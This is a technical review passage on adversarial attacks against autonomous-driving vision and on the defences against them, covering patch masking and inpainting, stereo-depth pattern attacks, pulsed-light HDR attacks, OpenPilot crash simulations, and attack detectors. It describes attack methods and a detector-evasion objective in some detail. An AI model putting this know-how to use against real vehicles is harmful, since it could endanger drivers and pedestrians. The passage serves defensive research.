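Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) look for the patch inside the segmentation network, and they tested their method on Cityscapes. In *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, they start from the observation that effective patches produce abnormally large feature values. Their defence, Z-Mask, measures how abnormal each value $h$ is:

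$$z = \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature channel over 500 clean training frames.

An isolated large $z$ may be harmless, so Z-Mask averages $z$ over large windows and then over smaller ones, multiplying the results so that only connected regions stand out. It does this for several layers and merges the results into two maps. The map from early layers has sharp outlines but also highlights harmless objects. The map that includes deeper layers is blurry, but harmless objects mostly fade from it. Z-Mask keeps the regions that stand out in both maps. If these regions are abnormal enough on average, it blacks them out and the network labels the masked frame. The final stage has only eight trained parameters, so it needs little training.

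These are the mIoU percentages on Cityscapes with patches of 300 × 600 pixels, leaving out the pixels under the patch:

| Network | No patch, no defence | No patch, Z-Mask | Patch, no defence | Patch, Z-Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet | 77.8 | 77.8 | 53.2 | 69.1 |
| BiSeNet | 68.7 | 68.4 | 22.0 | 62.1 |
| ICNet | 78.5 | 78.5 | 43.0 | 74.7 |

Z-Mask recovers between 65% and 89% of the performance lost to the attack and hardly reduces performance on clean frames, a far better trade-off than adversarial training achieved on Cityscapes. However, the attacker in this table did not know about Z-Mask.

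Rossolini and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks. One optimises the patch to spoil the mask as well as the labels, and the other to keep the abnormality score below the threshold that triggers masking. They varied the balance between the two goals in steps of 0.1. On DDRNet, neither attack did more damage than the ordinary patch, which left 69.1%. Patches that escaped detection altogether had no useful effect on the labels. Rossolini and colleagues argue that a patch needs large activations to do harm, so suppressing them also weakens the patch.

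That is a more convincing reason for robustness than a missing gradient, but it rests on experiments rather than a proof. In both attacks, the damage was also measured on the labels for the unmasked frame. A stricter test would follow the gradient through the mask to the labels the car would use, since a patch might succeed by being only partly covered or by making Z-Mask cover something else.

In tests with two object detectors on APRICOT's printed patches, Z-Mask gave a photograph with a patch a higher detection score than one without about 98.6% of the time. The tests covered only attack detection on general photographs, so the Cityscapes segmentation figures still come only from digital patches.

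### Repainting, and what later tests found

Blacking out a patch can itself confuse a network, so some defences repaint the region instead. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes Jedi, which slides a window over the image to find areas of high entropy, where pixel values are unusually varied. An autoencoder completes the outline of the suspected patch, and an inpainting program fills in the patch from its surroundings. The survey reports that Jedi had a detection rate of about 90% and restored correct predictions for up to 94% of the images on which patches had fooled the network. DIFFender and DiffPAD remove the patch with diffusion models, which can produce more realistic content than older inpainting methods.

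Repainting a patch with realistic content can misrepresent the scene. This does little harm if the patch is on a billboard and is repainted as plain wall. But if it is on the back of a van or a pedestrian's coat, the camera has no image of the surface without the patch, so repainting may remove part of the van or the person. Masking the patch in black instead leaves a visible gap that the planning software could treat as unknown.

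The repainting defences also left many attacks intact. *IAP* (2025) reports that an older, conspicuous patch, computed without regard to any defence, still succeeded against image classifiers in 46.8% of cases with Jedi, 35.5% with DIFFender and 33.2% with DiffPAD, but in only 2.7% with Segment and Complete. A new patch that people can hardly see succeeded in 100% of cases against Segment and Complete. Liu and colleagues had already found that their defence weakened as patches became fainter, because the patch finder had learned to detect strong ones. In the side-by-side comparison of repaired images in *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025), both Segment and Complete and DIFFender leave remnants of the patch, though DIFFender leaves fewer.

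*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), the broadest adaptive re-test, concludes that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. Segment and Complete was among those easily beaten, although it had lost only a point under its designers' own adaptive attack with 100 × 100 patches. Z-Mask and Jedi held up relatively well, which the paper attributes to their detecting properties that patches generally share. This agrees with Rossolini and colleagues' explanation.

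Two other defences that held up under attack are harder to judge. DIFFender resisted adaptive attacks better than another generative defence because its randomness made the attacks difficult to train. DiffPure seemed robust for a similar reason until attacks with better gradients removed much of its apparent robustness. PAD, which finds patches with a large general-purpose segmentation model, was largely unaffected. The paper attributes this to the model making gradients hard to optimise. By Athalye and colleagues' criteria, PAD should be tested with a better attack before anyone concludes that it is robust.

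PAD can also fail against attacks that are not adapted to it. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that PAD often missed all or part of the paper's patches in high-resolution driving scenes. PAD sometimes blacked out buildings behind pedestrians instead. Averaged over five datasets, the attack's success rate was 43.8% without PAD and 44.5% with it. A defence that withstands an adaptive attack on one kind of image can therefore still fail against a fixed attack on another.

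All these methods assume that the adversarial pattern occupies a limited region. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) notes that earlier defences had been evaluated only on patches. If a pattern covers a whole garment or car, a perfect mask also removes the person or car. The certified defence of Yatsura and colleagues does not need to locate the patch, but it also assumes a maximum patch size.

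### Patterns that shift the measured depth

Stripes can mislead a car without changing any label. A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side. If the point's position differs by $d$ pixels between them, its distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ the distance between the lenses. With $fB$ = 84, an obstacle 10 metres away has a $d$ of 8.4 pixels. A matching error of 4 pixels would place it at 19 metres or at 6.8. Such errors are rare on surfaces with varied texture, but on a regular pattern several positions match about equally well.

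Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) exploited this ambiguity in *Illusion of Depth*. On one commercial stereo camera, simple repeating patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Two classical matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo with lidar were also vulnerable. In a real driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. The team also projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of the vehicle seem closer than it was (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). Ordinary striped fences can cause the same error.

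In *DepthVanish*, an earlier physical attack on stereo depth, Xing, Cao and colleagues found that simply repeating a computed texture misled stereo depth in digital tests but worked poorly as a physical patch. They then also optimised the intervals between the repeated textures, and the resulting patch fooled a commercial stereo camera. The patterns in *Illusion of Depth* do not need this optimisation.

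Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that state-of-the-art defences were ineffective. A denoiser would be unlikely to help, since both camera images accurately show a patterned surface. A segmentation network could label the vehicle ahead correctly while the stereo system placed it several metres from its true position. Denoising the two images separately might also add small differences between them that make matching harder.

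Their own defence changes the matching by using the similarity scores between candidate matches to detect repeated patterns and suppress the false depth. They also modified the neural networks to respond differently to these patterns and tested the approach in simulation and on a real vehicle.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) comes closer to a direct test of image cleaning. Scratches on a cover in front of the lens alter the picture and shift the estimated depth. None of the image enhancement methods in the study neutralised the attack, and in daylight two of them left roughly 30% to 45% of the shift. Training the depth network on scratched images did not stop an attack re-optimised for the retrained network. A commercial stereo camera also produced a wrong combined depth estimate when one lens had a scratched cover and the other had a clean one.

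### Light pulses and merged exposures

Many cameras merge several exposures taken in quick succession into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) image, which keeps detail in both a bright sky and a dark underpass. This method assumes that the lighting stays the same between exposures. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke that assumption with external pulsed light. Some exposures then received much more light than others, and the merged image could be too dark, too bright or low in contrast.

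The effect varied widely across eight camera platforms. An iPhone 16 Pro produced extremely dark frames 50.0% of the time, and a home security camera did so 33.7% of the time. In a test with OpenPilot on a stationary device, 23.0% of frames showed severe darkening around a traffic cone. The cone's contrast with its background, relative to the noise, fell by up to 90.8%. OpenPilot's display also stopped showing the path markings it had shown under normal light. Domeke and colleagues do not attribute this to any particular part of the software, and a stationary test cannot show how a moving car would react. The attack needs a clear line of sight, and in simulation it worked best at short range and in low ambient light.

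A denoiser that receives the merged frame cannot undo most of this. It can brighten a dark frame, but doing so also amplifies the noise. If the cone originally differed from the road by ten times the noise at each pixel, a 90.8% fall leaves a difference slightly smaller than the noise. Averaging neighbouring pixels may recover the outline of a large cone, but detail that the camera has clipped to black or rounded away is lost. A generative model could fill in a convincing road scene there, but it might leave out the cone.

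The missing detail may still exist in one of the separate exposures, so Domeke and colleagues tried comparing the exposures and discarding the inconsistent one before merging. In a night-time test with three exposures, this defence found the corrupted one in all 756 cases and never rejected a clean one. The median brightness error fell from 60.5% to 12.6%. They used their own reconstruction software for the test because the processing inside commercial cameras is proprietary. If an attacker corrupted two of the three exposures in the same way, the clean one could look like the outlier. Some newer sensors capture the different brightness ranges at the same moment, which avoids the weakness this attack exploits.

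## Tests inside complete driving systems

The scores in earlier sections count pixels, labels or certificates, but a defence that restores many labels may not change how the car brakes or steers. Researchers have tested image defences on recorded video with real driver-assistance software. In separate work, they have simulated whole driving systems under attack in a closed loop, where the car's movements determine the next camera frame. Apparently no one has yet put an image denoiser in a closed loop.

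### Image defences in front of OpenPilot

OpenPilot uses a network called Supercombo to estimate the distance to the car ahead. Chen and colleagues, whose attacks on this network were described earlier, also tested several defences. They measured the error as the difference between the network's estimate under each attack and its estimate on the clean frame. A positive error places the car ahead too far away, which is the dangerous direction, and a negative error places it too close.

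The first four columns of numbers give the average error in metres under Auto-PGD (APGD). The last column gives the error under random noise alone.

| Defence | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m | 60–80 m, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 | 0.14 |
| Median blurring | 25.57 | 6.65 | 1.37 | 2.20 | −1.89 |
| Reduced colour depth | 28.87 | 7.89 | 0.75 | 0.94 | −2.57 |
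| Randomisation | 5.04 | −0.20 | −11.56 | −21.25 | −24.18 |
| Retraining on mixed attacks | 5.84 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 1.47 | −43.04 |
| Diffusion model (DiffPIR) | 4.98 | −1.05 | −3.90 | −3.77 | −5.27 |

Median blurring removes about a quarter of the error at close range. Randomisation, which randomly resizes and pads the image or adds random noise, removes most of it. Almost all of the remaining 5 metres comes from the defence, because the error at this range is 4.51 metres when the input contains only random noise.

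With randomisation, the estimated distance rises only from about 15 to 49 metres as the car ahead moves from 10 to 70 metres away, taking the middle of each range as the true distance. The network has become less sensitive to distance as well as to the attack. Random resizing probably contributes, since it changes the apparent size of the car ahead, an important distance cue for a single camera. Chen and colleagues instead point to the few pixels that a distant car occupies, which random changes can easily distort. The average error of −0.20 metres between 20 and 40 metres does not show that the estimates are accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

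DiffPIR restores the image with a diffusion model while repeatedly adjusting the result towards the input. It has the smallest error at close range and distorts estimates at long range much less than randomisation does. Under the CAP attack, which updates a pattern on the car ahead from frame to frame, the error at distances within 20 metres is 8.42 metres with DiffPIR and 29.62 metres without a defence.

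Chen and colleagues call their retraining adversarial training, but they used a fixed collection of attacked frames instead of computing new attacks at every step. The retrained network's error of −43 metres under random noise is hard to explain. They suggest that retraining made the network more accurate for nearby cars but less accurate for distant ones, yet at the same range its errors under the three computed attacks are all below 2 metres. The figure needs checking before anyone draws a conclusion from it.

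None of the attacks described in these tests was computed against the defences. Even the retrained networks apparently faced images prepared for the original network. All the gains in the table were therefore measured against fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks on image classifiers had already defeated random resizing and padding. GDMP, which guides its output towards the input as DiffPIR does, also fared poorly against adaptive attacks. An attacker who included randomisation or DiffPIR in the gradient calculation could probably restore much of the error that these defences removed.

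### A stop-sign test with a weak attack

Chen and colleagues also tested the object detector YOLOv8 on stop signs alone. Its mean average precision was 95.1% under Auto-PGD, 72.7% under a one-step attack and 70.5% under random noise. Auto-PGD is an iterative attack and did less damage than random noise, so it probably failed, unless the noise was much stronger. Chen and colleagues suggest that the single-class task limits Auto-PGD's effect, but the result also fits the warning signs of a weak attack described by Athalye and colleagues.

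Of the defences, DiffPIR gave the most consistent scores, between 93.7% and 99.5% under every attack. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar features for altered versions of the same picture, raised precision by at most 10 points. Retraining on one kind of attack could lower scores under another. After retraining on images of signs with computed stickers, YOLOv8 scored 40.8% under the one-step attack, 32 points lower than before.

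High precision after DiffPIR shows that diffusion restoration can preserve a stop sign well enough for a detector to find it. It is weak evidence of protection against attacks, because Auto-PGD had barely impaired detection before the images were restored.

### How a false distance becomes a crash

An error of 34 metres sounds like a certain collision, but the outcome depends on what the car was doing beforehand. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated this with OpenPilot 0.9.7 and the driving simulator MetaDrive. Their emergency brake uses the time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. For a car travelling at $v$ metres per second, it brakes at 90%, 95% and 100% of full force when this time falls below

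$$\frac{v}{3.8}, \qquad \frac{v}{5.8}, \qquad \frac{v}{9.8} \quad \text{seconds}$$

For a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres per second), the first threshold of 3.5 seconds corresponds to 47 metres. Between 20 and 40 metres, Auto-PGD adds only about 8 metres to the undefended estimate, so braking begins at a true distance of about 39 metres. That is easily enough to stop on a dry road, so the car never gets close enough for the 34-metre error to matter.

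Following a moving car is more dangerous. The gap may be only 15 metres, but the closing speed is nearly zero, so the time to collision is long and the emergency brake stays off. The attack raises the gap reported to the cruise control to about 49 metres, so the car speeds up.

In the simulations, the car approached slower traffic at 50 miles an hour in six scenarios, including sudden braking and another car cutting in. Chen, Xiao and colleagues added errors directly to the network's outputs rather than drawing patches in the simulated images, and based the size of the errors on earlier patch experiments. For the distance attack, the added error grew from 10 metres to 38 metres as the gap shrank below 20 metres. For the steering attack, they changed the curvature of the planned path by 3% while the car crossed a patch on the road.

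With no safety measures, every attacked run ended in an accident. OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, 10 of them when the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop. The table gives the percentage of accidents that each measure prevented.

| Safety measure | Distance attack | Steering attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake using the attacked distance | 19.2 | 40.0 | 25.8 |
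| Emergency brake with an independent sensor | 100 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40.0 | 48.3 | 69.2 |
| Learned backup controller with clean sensor data | 32.5 | 40.0 | 23.1 |

An independent distance sensor raised the emergency brake's success rate against the distance attack from 19% to 100%, but barely helped against the steering attack because it cannot correct a wrong path. The measures can interfere with one another. A driver alone prevented 69% of accidents under both attacks, but only about half when the emergency brake and limits on the control commands were also active. The brake had priority over the driver, even when steering would have worked better.

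These results suggest that a car with a working radar could avoid forward collisions without a denoiser to recover the camera's distance estimate. Steering depends more on the camera, and even a driver who reacted in one second prevented only 77.5% of steering accidents.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues' platform could test image defences indirectly, although they did not test any. Someone could inject the errors that remain after each defence in the OpenPilot table, about 26 metres for median blurring and 5 metres for DiffPIR, and count the crashes to see whether the difference between the two matters on the road.

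### Steering with uncertain lane lines

A driving system can also reduce the harm from an adversarial image without repairing it. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) tests this approach against a road patch that looks like dirt but makes OpenPilot steer out of its lane.

OpenPilot calculates its path as an average of the left lane line, the right lane line and a path that the network predicts directly, weighted by the network's confidence scores. As the car nears the patch, confidence in the lane lines drops, so the predicted path gains weight just as it bends the wrong way.

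Jiao and colleagues use a fall in confidence below a threshold as the signal to switch methods. They then estimate the uncertainty of every point on the lane lines:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model}}$$

The network outputs the first term itself. For the second, they run it 20 times with a random fifth of its units switched off and measure how much the predictions vary. They move each lane line inwards by its uncertainty, which leaves a corridor that narrows with distance, and give the less certain line less weight. With $c$ for the overall confidence, the new path is

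$$\text{path} = (1-c)\,p_{\text{corridor}} + c\,p_{\text{OpenPilot}}$$

The system also slows the car and reuses the most confident prediction from the last seven frames, or 0.35 seconds.

In closed-loop tests at 20 metres per second in the LGSVL simulator, the patch moved a car running the original OpenPilot 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, enough to leave a motorway lane. With the new method, the car moved 0.1 to 0.4 metres. The reduction ranged from 55% to 91%, depending on the patch's position and how much of it the attacker could alter.

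This is better evidence than a gain in mIoU because it measures where the car went. But the attacker had designed the patch for the original OpenPilot, and Jiao and colleagues describe no attack on their own method. The defence starts only when confidence falls, so a patch designed to bend the lane lines while keeping confidence high might never trigger it.

### End-to-end driving under attack

Some newer systems have no separate segmentation step. SimLingo, for example, uses a vision-language model to turn camera images directly into a planned path. A robust segmentation network cannot protect such a system, but a denoiser could still clean its input.

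Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attacked SimLingo on ten routes in the CARLA simulator, perturbing only one frame in ten. Their method encodes a frame with a generative model, shifts the encoded version and decodes it. It searches for a shift that changes the features SimLingo's image encoder extracts, especially those for the road ahead.

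SimLingo completed 100% of the routes without an attack, but only 17% on average under the new attack and 23% under PGD. This is a concern for defences that rely on correct frames to outweigh wrong ones, because a car that acts on one wrong frame moves to a different position, which affects every later frame.

Route completion alone can be misleading. An attack that changes the image's colours reduced it to zero, but the car stayed still and hit nothing. The off-road rate averaged 40% under the new attack, compared with 16% under PGD. An attacker might want either result, though a stationary car is usually less dangerous than one leaving the road.

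Zeng and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that ordinary purification would easily expose the strong noise from PGD, but they did not test any defence. Their own perturbations are smoother, and smooth changes were the ones that survived DiffPure.

The attack is also too slow for live use. It takes about 6.7 seconds per image on an RTX 4090 graphics card, and a camera running at 30 frames per second captures about 200 images in that time. Unlike real traffic, a simulator can pause for the calculation. Zeng and colleagues propose attacking at a few critical moments or printing the pattern in advance, but they have not tested either approach outside a computer.

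The transfer results give some support to keeping weights secret. Perturbations computed on SimLingo succeeded in only 13% of cases against TransFuser, which uses lidar as well as cameras. Perturbations computed on TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo in 47% of cases.

### Traffic signs in cars on sale

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on the sign recognition of commercial vehicles, whereas the systems above are research software or open to inspection. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions of particular systems. Most did not work on other vehicles, and the overall success rate was much lower than tests on academic models had suggested.

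They identify memory as a likely reason. Many commercial systems retain a sign after recognising it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign must fool the system in every frame as the car approaches. If frames were independent, an attack that hides a sign in 95% of them would hide it in all 60 frames of a two-second approach only about 5% of the time. Real frames resemble one another, so the true figure would be higher.

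If the driving system remembers signs it has detected, that memory would help a mediocre denoiser against an attack that hides a sign, since restoring the sign in one frame might be enough. When the attack creates a false sign, memory helps the attacker instead. The attacker needs to succeed only briefly, so the denoiser has to work throughout. Accuracy averaged over separate images does not show this difference.

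### Fitting a purifier between two frames

At 30 frames a second, a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds, and denoising, segmentation and planning each need part of that time. The running times below come from different machines and image sizes, so they give orders of magnitude but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Time per image | Hardware | Image size | Frames that arrive meanwhile |
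|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filters, tested by Chen, Wang and colleagues | about 20 ms | not stated | not stated | less than 1 |
| DiffPIR, same tests | 1–2 s | not stated | not stated | 30–60 |
| LightPure, with classification | about 200 ms | Jetson Orin Nano | mainly 32 × 32 | 6 |
| DBLP | about 230 ms | not stated | ImageNet photographs, size not stated | 7 |

Khalili, Bright and colleagues (2024) designed LightPure, a purifier for small devices. It adds noise once and removes it in a single pass with a generative adversarial network, whereas DiffPure takes many steps. On a Jetson board, an embedded computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, LightPure ran about ten times as fast as DiffPure. They tested it against attacks that used full gradients through the purifier and averaged over its random noise, which is a better test than most denoisers for driving have had. LightPure resisted these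 attacks better on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10.

A Cityscapes frame has 2,048 times as many pixels as LightPure's usual input, which takes 200 milliseconds to clean. If the time grew in proportion, one frame would take nearly seven minutes. This estimate is crude, because small images may leave much of a graphics processor idle, but it shows why the 200-millisecond figure can't be applied to segmentation of full frames. LightPure would be more useful for cleaning a small crop around a traffic sign, since a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels less than 3 metres in 200 milliseconds.

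Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, adapted Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, to remove perturbations in very few steps. They report about 0.2 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 53 seconds for DiffPure. Accuracy falls from 78.2% on clean images to 75.6% under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. They do not say whether the attacker's gradients passed through the purifier. Because DiffPure's scores were revised, such a small loss should be checked with an independent adaptive test.

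More processors could handle several frames in parallel and keep up with 30 frames a second, but each result would still arrive 0.2 seconds late. A car at 50 miles an hour covers about 4.5 metres in that time. The delay is short compared with a driver's reaction time of 2.5 seconds, so it might be acceptable for a backup check, but if the results were used for steering, it would delay every correction the car makes.

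### Recognising a frame that cannot be trusted

If the car cannot restore an image in time, it may still be able to detect that something is wrong. Maag and Fischer, in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2024), look for unusual uncertainty in the segmentation output. For a pixel with class probabilities $p_c$, they calculate the entropy

$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

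which is low when one class dominates and high when several are about equally likely. They average this and two similar measures over the frame and add the mean probability of every class. For Cityscapes, that gives 22 numbers. A simple classifier then decides whether the frame is clean. It needs no second pass through the segmentation network, so it should add little delay.

The classifier was trained on clean frames and one weak attack, then tested on other attacks with Cityscapes frames of 512 × 1024 pixels. With the best threshold for each test, accuracy was as high as 100%. Against an attack that removes pedestrians from the label map, the detector was 96.9% accurate on DeepLabv3+. This result is useful because the attack barely changes the mIoU.

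Iterated untargeted attacks were harder to detect. They often covered large areas with one wrong label at low uncertainty. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads probability across classes, not whether its most probable class is correct. A pixel with 99% probability for "road" has low entropy whether it shows asphalt or a pedestrian.

Maag and Fischer assume that the attacker does not know or does not target the detector. An adaptive attacker would add the detector to the attack objective:

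$$\max_{|\delta_k|\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \lambda \log p_{\text{clean}}\big(f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the segmentation network, $p_{\text{clean}}$ is the detector's probability that the frame is clean, and λ sets the weight given to avoiding detection. The detector with the best results is a logistic regression on averages of the network's output, so its gradient is easy to calculate. The attacker has to make the network produce wrong labels with normal-looking uncertainty, and the iterated attacks already came close to this although they weren't designed to.

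When a system compares the outputs of two tasks, an attacker must keep them consistent to avoid detection. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (2022), Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues estimate depth and segmentation from the same image and compare the edges in both outputs with those in the image. An attack on segmentation alone may erase a pedestrian's outline from the label map but leave it in the depth map. They report detecting up to 100% of attacked images, depending on the perturbation's strength, while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones.

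The paper also includes an attack that targets both tasks and the detector together. The attacker can try to remove the pedestrian from both outputs, but a small perturbation cannot remove a clearly visible outline from the image. The remaining edge is some evidence of an attack, but it is not conclusive because shadows and road markings also create edges that match no object.

A 5% false-alarm rate would be far too high for a moving car, because at 30 frames a second it means about 5,400 false alarms an hour. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a rate of about 1 in 108,000 frames. Requiring several alarms in a row before the car responds would help if false alarms were isolated, but an unusual street might trigger them continuously.

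After an alarm, the car still needs usable sensor data to drive. An independent distance sensor can support emergency braking, as in the OpenPilot simulations, but it cannot supply the lane lines that the camera detects. Reusing an earlier frame works only briefly. Jiao and colleagues store 0.35 seconds of data, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 7 metres. One of their road patches was 96 metres long and would take nearly five seconds to cross at that speed.

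The car can then only slow down or hand control to the driver, and an attacker can exploit that as well. Someone who only wants to stop traffic can deliberately trigger the detector with an otherwise harmless perturbation or patch, without having to fool the segmentation network unnoticed.
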